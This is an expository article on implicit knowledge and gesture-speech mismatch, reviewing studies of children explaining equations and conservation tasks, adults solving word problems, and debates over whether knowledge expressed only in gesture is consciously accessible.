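# Knowledge that cannot be put into words, and whether it is consciously available

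## What does it mean to know something without being able to say it?

Implicit knowledge is information that guides what a person does but that they do not or cannot report knowing. Explicit knowledge is information that a person can represent and report as a fact they know. In the nineteenth century, physicians noticed the difference in patients with memory loss. Psychologists have since studied it in healthy adults and in children explaining their schoolwork. They still disagree about whether implicit knowledge is conscious, partly because they use "conscious" to mean different things.

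A nine-year-old is given the problem 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 and writes 12 in the blank. The right answer is 7, since both sides of an equation must be equal, and she has added only the numbers to the left of the equal sign. When an experimenter asks how she got her answer, she says "I added 3 plus 4 plus 5" while pointing at the 3, the 4, the 5 and then the other 5, to the right of the equal sign. She mentions three numbers but points at four, as she might if she had added every number on the board and got 17. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998), in *Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture Is Not Tied to the Hands*, describe the same pairing of words and pointing on a problem of the same form. Researchers call an explanation a gesture-speech mismatch when the hands convey different information from the words. Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church (1993), in *Transitions in Concept Acquisition*, treat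 a mismatch as two beliefs about one problem, expressed at the same time.

The literature on gesture describes children both as aware and as unaware of ideas they express only with their hands. Garber and colleagues write that children "do have access to this knowledge", while the abstract of *Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning* (2007) describes information of this sort as "typically not consciously accessible". Scientific American's *Hands in the Air* says both: a boy who puts his hands under the two 6s in 4 + 3 + 6 = __ + 6 indicates "an awareness" of a strategy that would work, but mismatches between speech and gesture often capture knowledge of which the speaker "is not fully aware". It would be a mistake to look first for an experiment that settles the question, because "access" and "aware" have several meanings in these sentences, and so does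 failing to put something into words.

### Unsaid, out of reach, or beyond words

The phrase "cannot be put into words" covers three claims of very different strength.

In the weakest sense, the person just did not say what they know. For example, a woman asked how she got to work might answer "by bus" without mentioning that she changed at the station, though she would say so if anyone asked.

The claim that the person cannot say it now is stronger. Suppose a man meets a former neighbour in the street and cannot recall the neighbour's name. He knows the name, would recognise it in a list, and will probably remember it by the evening.

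The strongest claim is that no words would capture it. Most people recognise a close friend's voice on the telephone almost at once, and few could describe that voice well enough for a stranger to pick it out of ten others. (Whether anything is beyond words in the strict sense is open to argument. An acoustician's description might succeed where the friend's fails.)

It is easy to confuse three claims: that someone did not say something, that they could not say it, and that no words could express it. Evidence for one is rarely evidence for another. A transcript is enough to show that someone left something out. To show that they could not have said it, an experimenter would need to press them with different questions on several occasions, and would still be inferring inability from repeated failure. The claim that no words could express it is about language as much as about the speaker, so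 one speaker's silence is little evidence for it.

The strongest claim is plainly false for the child at the blackboard, because other nine-year-olds can put the idea into words. Garber and colleagues list "I added 3 plus 4 plus 5 plus 5 equals 17" among children's spoken explanations. So the question is whether this child was unable to mention adding all four numbers or merely did not.

Garber and colleagues counted a procedure as one that a child expressed only in gesture if it appeared in the child's gestures and in none of six spoken explanations, so that a single omission would not qualify. Even so, they concede that they can show only that children do not verbalise such knowledge, not that they cannot. They also say that the knowledge "appears to be inaccessible to verbal report". The word "appears" matters, because the experimenter's question could itself explain the omission. Each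 child was asked how he or she had arrived at a particular answer, and adding all four numbers does not produce 12. A child who had considered that procedure and dropped it would be answering correctly if she left it out of all six explanations.

This is one of two general reasons Garber and colleagues give for thinking that verbal reports miss part of what people know. The usual methods may fail to tap the knowledge, or the knowledge may be inaccessible to report. A verbal report here is any spoken, written or signed statement in which someone says what they perceive, know or did. Signing counts because a deaf signer who explains her arithmetic with her hands is stating it in a language. The pointing child also uses her hands, but her case is puzzling because she points at numbers without asserting anything about them, or at least without obviously doing so.

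Garber and colleagues favour inaccessibility. They suggest that it arises because the child holds the idea in a symbolic but nonverbal format, which she has to re-encode before she can say it. They argue that if this step were mere translation, children would not need to reach a state of readiness before taking it. If they are right, the pointing child resembles the man who cannot recall his neighbour's name, in that the words exist but she cannot yet produce them. The reason is different, because she has not yet connected the words to her idea, whereas he had already connected the name to the person.

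### Where the line between implicit and explicit falls

By the definitions above, the child's idea of adding all four numbers is implicit because she does not report it. The definitions do not settle whether the idea is also unconscious. Many researchers have taken a position on that question, and they have drawn the line between implicit and explicit in different places depending on what they were studying.

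In research on memory, Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, calls memory explicit when a task requires conscious recollection of an earlier experience, and implicit when the experience changes performance on a task that does not require recollecting it. The best-known historical case he cites comes from the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède, who used a pin to prick the hand of a woman with amnesia. She later refused to shake hands with him, although she did not remember the pinprick.

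Implicit memory can also show in speech, as another of Schacter's examples illustrates. In 1889 the Russian physician Sergei Korsakoff described a patient who had no explicit memory of the electric shocks Korsakoff had given him. When Korsakoff showed him the case that held the apparatus, the patient remarked that the doctor had probably come to electrify him. This is implicit memory in Schacter's sense, because the patient lacked the recollection that would have told him why the thought occurred to him. A person can therefore say something true because of an experience they cannot recall, so "implicit" in memory research does not mean "unsaid".

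Schacter preferred "implicit" to "unconscious" because the older word had acquired too many meanings, several of which did not fit the phenomena. He meant his own terms to describe a person's experience at the moment of retrieval, and he left open whether one memory system or several underlay it.

Research on learning runs into the difficulty that he was trying to avoid. Researchers commonly define implicit learning as whatever a person learns outside awareness. Reber (2013), a neuroscientist who reviewed the field, objects that no one can apply this definition without first defining consciousness precisely. He also raises a practical problem. The brain's memory systems work in parallel, so someone practising a task may pick up both a skill and some facts about it. Awareness of the facts then makes it hard to classify the skill by asking what the learner was aware of. The natural response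 is to sort learning by the memory system that produces it and investigate awareness afterwards. Whether the child's knowledge is implicit would then be a question about mechanism, and her silence would be one clue among others.

In the study of child development, a two-way split has seemed too coarse. Karmiloff-Smith (1986) argues in *From meta-processes to conscious access* that knowledge passes through four levels as a child repeatedly "redescribes" it, copying it internally into a form that is less detailed but more accessible.

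| Level | What the child can do with the knowledge | Open to consciousness? | Open to verbal statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Run a procedure as a whole, without getting at its parts | No | No |
| Primary explicit | Link and compare the parts of different procedures, within one format (spatial, say, or linguistic) | No | No |
| Secondary explicit | Reach the knowledge consciously, still in its original format | Yes | Not necessarily |
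| Tertiary explicit | Connect the same knowledge across formats through a shared abstract code | Yes | Frequently |

Two rows here do not fit a simple division between implicit and explicit. At the primary level, knowledge is explicit but still unconscious. Karmiloff-Smith's evidence is that children who have mastered a form of words go through a period of "repairing" utterances that were already grammatical and clear. She takes this as a sign that they are reorganising what they know without being aware of it. At the secondary level, knowledge is conscious and may have no verbal form. The pointing child's idea might belong at this level, and Garber and colleagues cite Karmiloff-Smith when they describe knowledge of this kind as "neither fully implicit nor fully explicit". The support for this is weaker than the scheme suggests, because Karmiloff-Smith calls the division between the two upper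 levels speculation, and her data in that paper concern words such as articles, not arithmetic or gesture. She makes a stronger case for her general complaint that developmental researchers often use "implicit" just to name the problem, without explaining how the child stores the knowledge or what the child can do with it.

### Asking directly and asking indirectly

To find implicit knowledge, however they define it, researchers need a question that a person can answer without stating that knowledge. In a direct test, the researcher asks about the fact itself. In an indirect test, the researcher never mentions the fact, but knowing it affects the result.

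Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, illustrate the difference with a word, such as "butter", flashed on a screen too briefly for the viewer to report seeing it. Asking "Which word did I just flash?" is a direct test, and the viewer has no answer. Asking the viewer to name some milk products is an indirect test, and people who have just been shown "butter" in this way list it more often than people who have not. Dienes and Perner suggest that the flash leaves the viewer with the meaning *butter* but no representation that any particular thing in front of them was a word with that meaning. The meaning alone is enough to influence which milk products they list, but not to let them say which word was flashed.

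Their account also explains why viewers do better on the direct question when the experimenter tells them to guess. They can then say whatever comes to mind first, as they would with the milk products. The question is still about the flashed word, but they no longer treat it that way. Classifying a test as direct or indirect therefore requires looking at how people approach the question as well as how it is worded.

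Claparède's patient fits the same pattern. Asking her whether he had pricked her would have been a direct test of her memory, and holding out his hand was an indirect one. For the child at the blackboard, a direct test would be to ask whether she had thought of adding all four numbers. The experimenter's actual question, how she got 12, comes close to this but may well miss it, for the reason given earlier. An indirect test might be to ask her how good an answer 17 would be, without mentioning how anyone would get it.

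### Two things "conscious" can mean

Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argues that the word "conscious" covers at least two different properties. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as tasting coffee or having a toothache. Block says he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access-conscious states, but he grants that what people can report is often the best practical guide to access consciousness. The distinction is influential but has critics, including Paternoster, who would replace it with a single notion of consciousness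 that comes in degrees.

The dispute about unsaid knowledge is mainly about access. Gesture researchers ask whether a nine-year-old who runs her finger past an equal sign can do anything with the idea besides point, not what the experience is like for her. Block calls this kind of readiness for use being "poised", and Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, explains that for Block being poised to do something is being disposed to do it in a certain way. A disposition can exist while nothing triggers it, just as the woman on the bus was disposed all along to mention the change at the station. The child's idea could therefore be consciously available to her in Block's sense when she is neither using it nor talking about it. It could also be unavailable while guiding her finger, if pointing is all she can do with it.

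### What hangs on the answer

People often infer that someone who did not mention something does not know it. If knowledge can be available to a person who does not state it, that inference is weak, especially when the question invited a different answer. People also infer that someone who pointed at something must have had it in mind. Patients with blindsight give a reason to doubt this second inference. They have damage to the primary visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when an experimenter shows some of them a line there and asks them to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. Block denies that their guesses amount to access, since the patients cannot use the information as a premise or act on it unprompted. If pointing accurately were enough to show that the child was aware, guessing accurately would be enough to show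 that the blindsight patient was too. If awareness required a spoken statement, neither of them would qualify, and no chimpanzee would either.

Outside the laboratory, people constantly make both inferences without much theory. In *Assessing knowledge conveyed in gesture*, 20 teachers and 20 undergraduates with no training in coding gesture watched videotapes of 12 children explaining how they had solved equations. Six of the children expressed one strategy in speech and a different one in gesture. When the adults described how those six had reasoned, they often credited them with strategies the children had not expressed in speech. The adults presumably took at least some of these strategies from the children's gestures.

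## What do gestures show that speech leaves out?

The adults who watched those videotapes heard each child's words while they looked at the hands. Researchers who code gesture instead score speech and gestures separately and compare the results afterwards, because someone who has just heard a girl say that she added 3, 4 and 5 may notice her pointing only to those three numbers.

### Scoring the hands without the voice

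*Gestures convey substantive information about a child's thoughts to ordinary listeners* (Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer, 1999) used this method with 46 children aged five to eight. One observer listened to the sound without the picture and noted each explanation a child gave in speech. Another watched the picture without the sound and noted each explanation in gesture. The researchers then compared the two records to find the mismatches. Of 368 explanations, 123 were mismatches, 119 were matches and 126 came with no gesture. When two coders scored the same material, they agreed on 89% of the spoken explanations, 85% of the gestured ones and 94% of the decisions about how the two were related.

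Coders who watch without sound need a way to tell what a gesture means. Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow (1992), in *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?*, describe how researchers build a lexicon for this. They record which gestures accompany which spoken explanations in a pilot group, and treat the gesture that most often accompanies an explanation as its equivalent. If children who say they added every number usually point at every number, then pointing at every number is coded as "add all the numbers", whatever the child is saying at the time.

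Researchers who study equations work with six common procedures. Four of them cover every explanation on the videotapes in *Assessing knowledge conveyed in gesture*. On the problem 5 + 6 + 7 = __ + 7, where the right answer is 11, they look like this:

| Procedure | Answer | In words | In gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all the numbers | 25 | "I added 5 plus 6 plus 7 plus 7" | Point at the 5, the 6, the left 7, the right 7 and the answer |
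| Add up to the equal sign | 18 | "I added 5 plus 6 plus 7" | Point at the 5, the 6 and the left 7 |
| Group | 11 | The 7s are the same, so just add the 5 and the 6 | Point at the 5 and the 6, perhaps with two fingers in a V |
| Equalize | 11 | Both sides have to come to the same amount | Sweep a hand under the left side, then under the right side |

A child can gesture a wrong procedure as easily as a right one. The nine-year-old who described adding three numbers while pointing at four was gesturing "add all the numbers", which is no more correct than the procedure she described. "Gesture-only knowledge" is a loose use of "knowledge" because it covers mistaken ideas as well as correct ones.

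### Conservation and equations

In 1986 Church and Goldin-Meadow studied mismatches on conservation tasks, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used to test whether a child understands that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. An experimenter pours water from a tall glass into a wide dish, or spreads out one of two equal rows of checkers, and asks whether the amounts are still the same and why. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe a girl who talked about height, saying "the dish is lower than the glass", while she showed width with her hand, holding it in a wide C near the dish and a narrower C near the glass.

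The children were between five and eight, and each gave six explanations before instruction. Those whose gestures had often mismatched their speech were more likely than the others to finish with a new justification for saying the amounts were equal. This measure of progress is slightly circular, because mismatches are also defined partly by spoken justifications. Church removed the problem in 1987 by counting correct judgements instead, and the result held. She and Goldin-Meadow had also found that most of the children who first voiced a conservation explanation after training had already expressed it in gesture before training.

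Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow ran the corresponding study on equations in 1988, with 37 children aged nine and ten. None of them solved any of the six problems on the first test. Thirteen children's gestures and speech mismatched in at least half of their explanations, while the other 24 children's did so less often or never. The researchers taught all the children that the two sides of an equation are equal, then tested them on more addition problems and on multiplication problems, which they had not practised. Eight of the 13 frequent mismatchers succeeded on both, compared with 6 of the other 24. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in a hundred. Because every child had started from zero, the study avoided a flaw that the psychologist Charles Brainerd had found in earlier studies of readiness to learn, where some children had a head start.

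*Gestures can help children learn mathematics*, a later review, states without qualification that children who produce mismatches on a problem are ready to learn it. These results don't fully support that claim, because five of the 13 children who produced mismatches did not succeed.

### Two ideas about one problem

In a 1993 model based on these findings, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues propose that a child who is about to learn a concept has two or more ideas about the same problem active at once, and that this causes mismatches. An adult who notices a mismatch could tell that the child is ready for help and what she needs help with. The researchers connect this to the "zone of proximal development", the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the distance between what a child can do alone and what she can do with guidance.

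In the model, a child who is asked to explain a solution draws on one of the procedures she has for it. If she can express that procedure in both words and gesture, the two match. If she can express it only in gesture, she gestures it, picks another procedure that she can say, and produces a mismatch. If she has *T* procedures altogether and can express *B* of them both ways, her chance of a match on any one problem is *B*/*T*. A child with two procedures that she can both say and gesture, and one that she can only gesture, has a 2/3 chance and should match on four problems out of six.

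Goldin-Meadow and colleagues compared this with a model in which the procedure a child expresses in gesture is independent of the one she expresses in speech. If a child has *G* procedures in gesture, *S* in speech, and *B* in both, the chance that she expresses the same one both ways is *B*/(*G* × *S*). For the child just described, that is 2/(3 × 2), or 1/3, so under this model her gesture and speech should match on only two of six problems.

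The researchers tested both models on 58 children from a training study by Alibali and Goldin-Meadow, of whom 35 mismatched often and 23 seldom. The model with a shared stock of ideas predicted 38 and 20, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The independent model predicted 48 and 10, which is too far off for chance to explain. The researchers estimated each child's stock of procedures from the same six explanations that the models then had to predict, which made the test easier, but the independent model had the same advantage and still failed. In *Mind Hidden in Our Hands*, Goldin-Meadow (2024) continues to describe gesture as integrated with the spoken or signed language it accompanies.

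A mismatch might also arise after the fact, if a child solved the problem with one procedure and thought of another only when an adult asked her to explain. To check this, Goldin-Meadow and three co-workers had children try to solve equations while remembering a list of words. Hardly any of the children solved the equations. Those who had mismatched often on an earlier test remembered fewer of the words, as one would expect if they were using two procedures while the others used one. The experiment shows that these children had less capacity to spare, but the idea that a second procedure was taking it up is an inference.

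All of the frequent mismatchers in that experiment gave some correct explanations, all but one only in gesture, yet they got the equations wrong. This differs from the usual examples of implicit knowledge. A typist who cannot say where the letters are on the keyboard still hits the right keys, but these children gestured a correct procedure that they neither stated nor used to get their answers.

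In the training study, children began by expressing the same wrong procedure in speech and gesture, went through a period of mismatches, and ended by expressing the same correct procedure in both. But mismatches do not always lead to learning. Church observed children over several months without training them, and many went from mismatches back to a single wrong idea.

### How much never gets said

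A child whose gestures don't match their speech might describe one procedure in words and another in gesture, then swap them on the next problem. To find out how often children expressed a procedure only in gesture, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues checked whether each procedure appeared in speech, gesture or both across all six explanations from each of the 58 children.

| Average number of procedures per child | Frequent mismatchers (35) | Other children (23) |
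|---|---|---|
| In both gesture and speech | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Only in gesture | 1.77 | 0.52 |
| Only in speech | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Total | 3.37 | 2.09 |

Among the frequent mismatchers, about 60% of the procedures that appeared in gesture never appeared in speech. Across all 58 children, the figure was about half. Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer are suitably cautious when they write that the information in a mismatching gesture is "often" not expressed anywhere in the child's speech.

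The imbalance between gesture and speech was greater for correct procedures. Thirty-four of the 58 children expressed at least one correct procedure before instruction, and 26 of those 34 did so only in gesture. No child expressed a correct procedure in speech without also gesturing it at some point.

New ideas may appear in gesture before speech only in certain subjects. Conservation and equations both involve spatial reasoning, and it is easy to sweep a hand under each side of an equation. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues suggest that in moral reasoning, where talk may be essential to acquiring the concept, new ideas could well appear in speech first.

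### What untrained observers pick up

Trained coders who can replay a video might read ideas into children's gestures. To test whether people could see these ideas without training or replay, Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer had 16 undergraduates watch children doing conservation tasks live. For each task, the students had a list of six to eight explanations and ticked those the child had given. They ticked an explanation 37% of the time when a child had expressed it only in gesture, and 7% of the time when the children they watched had not expressed it at all. Fifteen of the 16 students ticked explanations more often when a child had expressed them only in gesture than when no child had expressed them.

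The students still missed most of what the children conveyed only in gesture. The list in front of them also included the right meaning, and Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer acknowledge that the list may have suggested explanations to them. Mismatching gestures even made the children's speech harder to follow. The students recognised 82% of spoken explanations without gesture, but only 70% of those with a mismatching gesture.

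In *Assessing knowledge conveyed in gesture*, Alibali, Flevares and Goldin-Meadow had the adults describe the children's knowledge without giving them a list. For the six children whose gestures did not match their speech, the descriptions contained 94 strategies that the child had not put into words, and 49 of these corresponded to the child's gestures. To estimate how many of the 49 might have come from the adults' own knowledge of arithmetic, the researchers paired each mismatching child with one who had said the same thing with matching gestures. An adult mentioned the mismatching children's gestured strategies 1.23 times on average when describing those children and 0.28 times when describing their counterparts. The teachers were no more sensitive to gesture than the undergraduates.

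The researchers' statement that adults "attributed" the extra strategies to the children is misleading. An adult explicitly credited the child with the gestured strategy in only one of the 49 cases. In 18 cases, the adult mentioned the strategy to say that the child did not understand it. In the other 30, the adult expressed it only in gesture, producing a mismatch of their own. These gestures nearly always differed in form from the child's, so the adults were not merely imitating them.

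Many of the observers said afterwards that they had not noticed the children's gestures or had not paid attention to them. Fourteen of the 40 mentioned gestures at some point, but they were no better than the others at picking up what the gestures conveyed. Like the children, the observers took in an idea and expressed it with their hands without reporting it.

### Do coders read too much into pointing?

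Garber and colleagues argue that gesture conveys what speakers know partly because observers can interpret it reliably and consistently. Ordinary adults' success at this supports the argument and makes it unlikely that the readings are peculiar to one laboratory. But people can agree about a gesture and all be wrong about the child. Coders use a lexicon of what each gesture usually accompanies, and they apply it when the child is saying something else, so two coders who share a lexicon will share any mistakes this causes. For example, pointing at four numbers usually goes with adding them, but a child might also touch all four to show which problem she means, or because her finger was following her eyes along the row.

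In *Assessing knowledge conveyed in gesture*, a girl working on the problem 7 + 6 + 4 = 7 + __ said that she had added the three numbers on the left, but she also pointed at the 7 on the right. The coders scored her gesture as adding all the numbers. One of the undergraduates in the study thought that the girl's finger had "scanned over" the second 7, and that she had noticed it and then ignored it. Both interpretations fit the movement, but they imply that the girl had quite different ideas about the problem.

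Better support for the coders comes from what children do later. Many children went on to say what they had gestured on conservation tasks, which would be hard to explain if the gestures had been idle. A 1976 study by Robert Siegler is also relevant because it checked a nonverbal sign against a separate test. He asked five-year-olds and eight-year-olds which side of a balance scale would go down. Both groups went by weight alone, but the eight-year-olds moved their heads in a way that suggested they were also aware of how far the weights were from the centre. A further test confirmed that they had taken in the distance, and they also gained more from instruction. Pointing at equations needs a similar check, and Goldin-Meadow and colleagues attempted one by asking children to judge possible answers.

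### Does mismatch itself predict learning?

Stone, Webb and Mahootian looked for the same pattern in 1991 among 15-year-olds working out what makes a rod bend. The teenagers' gestures and speech mismatched about as often as the younger children's had, and coders could score the gestures reliably. But mismatches did not predict who would learn.

Perry and colleagues replied that Stone's team had left out every explanation without a meaningful gesture. On their theory, a speech-only explanation is evidence that the child has a single idea, so leaving it out makes some children look more divided than they are. They showed that their own 1988 result disappears under Stone's method. Nine of the 17 children then classed as frequent mismatchers succeeded, compared with 5 of the 13 classed as infrequent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

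The reply weakens the original finding as much as it explains the failure to repeat it. Seven of the 37 children in 1988 had not gestured, and Perry and colleagues had counted them among those who seldom mismatched. The published proportions imply that none of the seven succeeded. Without them, and with the rest classified as before, 8 of the 13 frequent mismatchers succeeded, as did 6 of the other 17. By the same statistical test, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Much of the original result therefore depends on assuming that children who don't gesture have only one idea. They may instead have two ideas but not be inclined to gesture. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues take this possibility seriously and report that some children who never gestured in the later training study did learn.

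Perry and colleagues also doubted that Stone's training was the right kind. In Perry's earlier work, teaching children a procedure for solving addition equations had helped frequent and infrequent mismatchers equally, and almost none of them could extend it to multiplication. The groups differed only when children were taught the principle instead. The objection is fair, but it narrows the claim to learning that carries over to new kinds of problem. Perry and colleagues concede that better counting would probably not have separated Stone's learners from the teenagers who failed both before and after training.

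AudiologyOnline describes later supporting experiments at the University of Chicago with 40 deaf children, aged nine to 12 and fluent in American Sign Language. The researchers distinguished the children's signs from gestures like those hearing children make. Children whose gestures expressed different ideas from their signs were ready to learn to solve the problems. Since these children both signed and gestured with their hands, the link with learning cannot depend on a contrast between hand and voice. But Goldin-Meadow was again one of the researchers, so this is not an independent replication.

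Mismatch may predict learning because it is one symptom of the variability children tend to show when they are about to learn something. The evidence rules out the simplest versions of this explanation. In the 1988 study, every child got every problem wrong on the first test, so none stood out by being right some of the time. Age, school grade and mathematical ability did not explain the result either. Removing mismatch from the statistical analysis made it significantly worse at predicting success, but removing any one of these did not. In the group of 58, the frequent mismatchers expressed an average of 1.60 procedures in speech and the other children 1.57, so what the two groups said was about equally varied.

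The frequent mismatchers did have more procedures in total, and that alone could explain why they learn more readily. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues could accept this, since their model attributes readiness to having several ideas active at once. But then their success in predicting learning would not be evidence that an unsaid idea is a special kind of knowledge. To test that, researchers would need to compare children who have the same number of procedures, some of whom say all of them and some of whom express one only in gesture.

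## Can speakers use what only their hands express?

A child's learning is only indirect evidence that she already had the idea coders saw in her gestures, because a lesson comes between the gesture and the test. In 1998, Garber and colleagues tested this more directly. They asked whether a child who had expressed a procedure only with her hands could use it in another task, before any lesson and without having to gesture or explain herself.

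### Rating answers instead of explaining them

The researchers screened 64 fourth-graders from parochial schools in Chicago and kept 55, excluding six who had solved at least half of the equations, one whose hands were out of the camera's view, and two who gave every answer the same rating. Each child solved six equations on paper and explained the answers at a chalkboard. A second experimenter then wrote more equations with the blanks already filled in and asked the child to rate each answer as "Right" (scored 4), "Maybe Right" (3), "Maybe Wrong" (2) or "Wrong" (1). The experimenter explained beforehand that a problem might have more than one solution, so a child could accept a new answer without giving up her own.

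For each equation, the children rated six answers, one for each common procedure. On 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, for example, the incorrect procedures gave 17 (adding all the numbers), 12 (adding up to the equal sign) and 3 (carrying a number across unchanged). The three correct procedures all give 7, so to tell them apart the experimenter wrote 7 for equalizing, 3 + 4 for grouping, and 12 − 5 for adding up the left side and subtracting the 5 on the right.

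Thirty-seven of the children expressed none of the six procedures in gesture alone. Their ratings served as a check on the method. On average, they rated answers from procedures they had put into words at 2.92 and answers from procedures they had not expressed at 1.77, as expected if the ratings reflect what children know.

The other 18 children had expressed at least one of the six procedures only in gesture. The researchers dropped one boy who rated the procedures he had never expressed above the ones he had. The remaining 17 gave average ratings of 2.99 to procedures they had spoken, 2.05 to procedures they had only gestured, and 1.55 to procedures they had not expressed. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 2.05 and 1.55 less than once in a thousand times.

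Garber and colleagues then tested other explanations for the result. A child who gestured grouping might think of the answer as 7 and not recognise it in 3 + 4, so they recalculated the averages, counting all three correct answers towards any correct procedure. The children might also just have been good at spotting right answers, since many of the gesture-only procedures were correct, so the researchers looked at the three incorrect procedures alone. Only eight children had gestured one of these without ever saying it.

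| Analysis | Children | Spoken | Only gestured | Not expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer counts for one procedure | 17 | 2.99 | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Any correct answer counts for any correct procedure | 16 | 3.03 | 1.86 | 1.25 |
| Incorrect procedures only | 8 | 3.17 | 2.31 | 1.17 |

The last row includes only wrong answers, so a preference for right answers cannot explain why these eight children rated the procedures they had gestured above the ones they had not expressed. The difference between spoken and gestured procedures in that row is small enough to be due to chance.

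### What a higher rating proves

The 17 children averaged only about 1.2 gesture-only procedures each, so for most of them the middle figure comes from a single procedure. This matters because some procedures may look more sensible than others to anyone. Copying a 3 into the blank is strange, and a child who had never thought of either procedure might still rate 17, the sum of all the numbers, above 3. If children also gesture adding all the numbers more often than copying one, they will seem to favour what they gestured.

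Ruling this out requires comparing ratings of the same answer by children who gestured the procedure behind it and children who did not. Garber and colleagues instead compared each child's ratings of different procedures. Their figures are a reason for caution, because the 37 children with no gesture-only procedures gave 1.77 to procedures they had never expressed, not far below the 2.05 that the 17 children with gesture-only procedures gave to those they had gestured. Given how much ratings varied within each group, chance would produce a difference of that size about one time in five. The 17 may have been stricter markers. Comparing ratings by the same child allows for that, but not for differences between the procedures.

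Even if the ratings depend on the child's own ideas, a higher rating might reflect only a feeling of familiarity, without any recognition of where the answer came from. The child cannot just have remembered the number from her own explanation, because the equations were different. On 6 + 3 + 8 = __ + 8, the answer 25 should seem familiar only to someone who adds all four numbers, however briefly. But she might add them without attending to it and be left with a vague sense that 25 isn't silly, or she might think "that's what you get if you add everything". She could choose the same rating either way. The experimenter did not ask for reasons, and researchers disagree about how much a rating alone implies about the form in which she holds the idea.

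The average for gesture-only procedures is also very close to 2, which means "Maybe Wrong". Six of the 17 children used "Right" equally often for procedures they had only gestured and procedures they had not expressed, but 15 used "Wrong" at different rates for the two. So for several children, the effect was a greater reluctance to reject what they had gestured, which is a weak form of acceptance.

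Garber and colleagues take the lower ratings for gestured procedures as a sign that children have less access to them than to spoken ones. But the scale measures what a child accepts, and she may have thought of procedures that she does not accept. A girl who considered adding all four numbers and decided against it would have excellent access to that procedure but would still rate 17 "Maybe Wrong" or "Wrong".

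Neither the ratings nor the six explanations show whether the children could have put these procedures into words. The experimenter could have tested this more fairly by pointing to an answer such as 17 after the last rating and asking how someone might have got it. The check on gesture coding also needs to be repeated with other measures. A later paper, *The effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math equivalence*, recommends comparing mismatch with a second test given before the lesson to see how well mismatch measures implicit knowledge.

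### When adults' words and hands disagree

Judging someone else's answer on a chalkboard is an easy way to use an idea. It would be stronger evidence if an idea that people show in gesture then affected how they solved a problem. Alibali, Bassok and colleagues (1999), in *Illuminating Mental Representations Through Speech and Gesture*, looked for this effect in 20 undergraduates working on algebra word problems.

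In one problem, a bookcase has six shelves, with 15 books on the top shelf and 45 on the bottom, and the number of books goes up by the same amount from each shelf to the next. Adding up the books on each shelf (15, 21, 27 and so on) gives a total of 180, and so does multiplying the average of the top and bottom shelves, 30, by six. Adding suits someone who thinks of the change as a series of steps, and averaging suits someone who thinks of it as continuous, as in another problem where hot air flows into a balloon at a steadily rising rate.

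Each student read a problem, handed it back, described it to a person posing as another participant, and then said how to solve it. Coders, again working without sound, classed sweeping or arcing movements as continuous and a run of three or more taps or points as discrete. The researchers had good reason to look at gestures, since students could take their words from the printed problem but not their gestures.

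On 28% of the problems, the students' words and gestures presented the change in the same way, and the students were then very likely to use the strategy that fitted both. On another 28%, their words and gestures conflicted, and they were much less likely to use the strategy that fitted their words. They were about as likely to use the one that fitted their gestures as the one that fitted their words. On the rest, the gestures favoured neither view or did not show the change at all.

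This even split is weaker evidence than it seems, because adults tend to add on both kinds of problem. A student who described a continuous change while tapping out steps might well have added anyway. Better evidence comes from comparing descriptions with similar words but different gestures. When students described steps in both words and gestures, they always added and never averaged, but when only their words described steps, they added less often. When they described a continuous change in words, they averaged more often than they added if their gestures were also continuous, and averaged less often if their gestures were not.

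So the students' hands conveyed information about their thinking that their words did not. But the students might still have been able to put it into words. In another problem, a farmer's daily potato harvest "increased steadily" over a week. A student who uses that phrase may only be repeating the problem's wording, and if asked, she might readily say that she pictures the harvest one day at a time.

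Alibali and colleagues also found that some students presented a change as continuous, in words or in gesture, but then could not find a strategy that used this idea. Some gave up, some improvised and some seemed to start again by thinking in steps. Since people also fail to use ideas they have just said aloud, a child who gestures a correct procedure and still gets the equation wrong is not showing a weakness peculiar to gesture.

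In another experiment, adults used what they had gestured even though this made them perform worse. Goldin-Meadow describes the study, which she published with Sian Beilock in 2010, in *The Mind Hidden in Our Hands* (2024). Adults solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The smallest disc was light enough to lift with one hand. When the adults explained their moves, they sometimes gestured moving this disc with one hand and sometimes with two. Half of them then solved the puzzle again with a smallest disc that took two hands to lift. The more one-handed gestures they had made, the more moves and time they needed. Changing the disc made no difference to adults who had not explained their moves in between, and so had not gestured.

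The rules of the puzzle concern size, so a player can explain every move without mentioning weight. But a one-handed gesture shows that the disc is light, and these adults later acted as if it still were. The information influenced their behaviour, but a person who can use a fact deliberately should also be able to set it aside once it is no longer true. The adults had a strong hint that the disc was no longer light as soon as they tried to lift it. Their slower performance looks more like the effect of habit than of reasoning from something they knew.

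### Telling children to gesture

If children have ideas they express only in gesture, asking them to gesture should bring out more of them. Sara Broaders and three co-workers tested this in *Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning*. Jarrett (2007) describes their experiments for the British Psychological Society in *Gesturing unlocks children's maths skills*.

The first experiment involved 106 children aged nine and ten, who tried to solve equations such as 6 + 3 + 7 = __ + 7 and explained their answers. The experimenters later told some of them to use their hands while explaining. All the children got the equations wrong, but those told to gesture expressed new strategies with their hands that they had not previously put into words. Many of these were correct, such as making the two sides equal.

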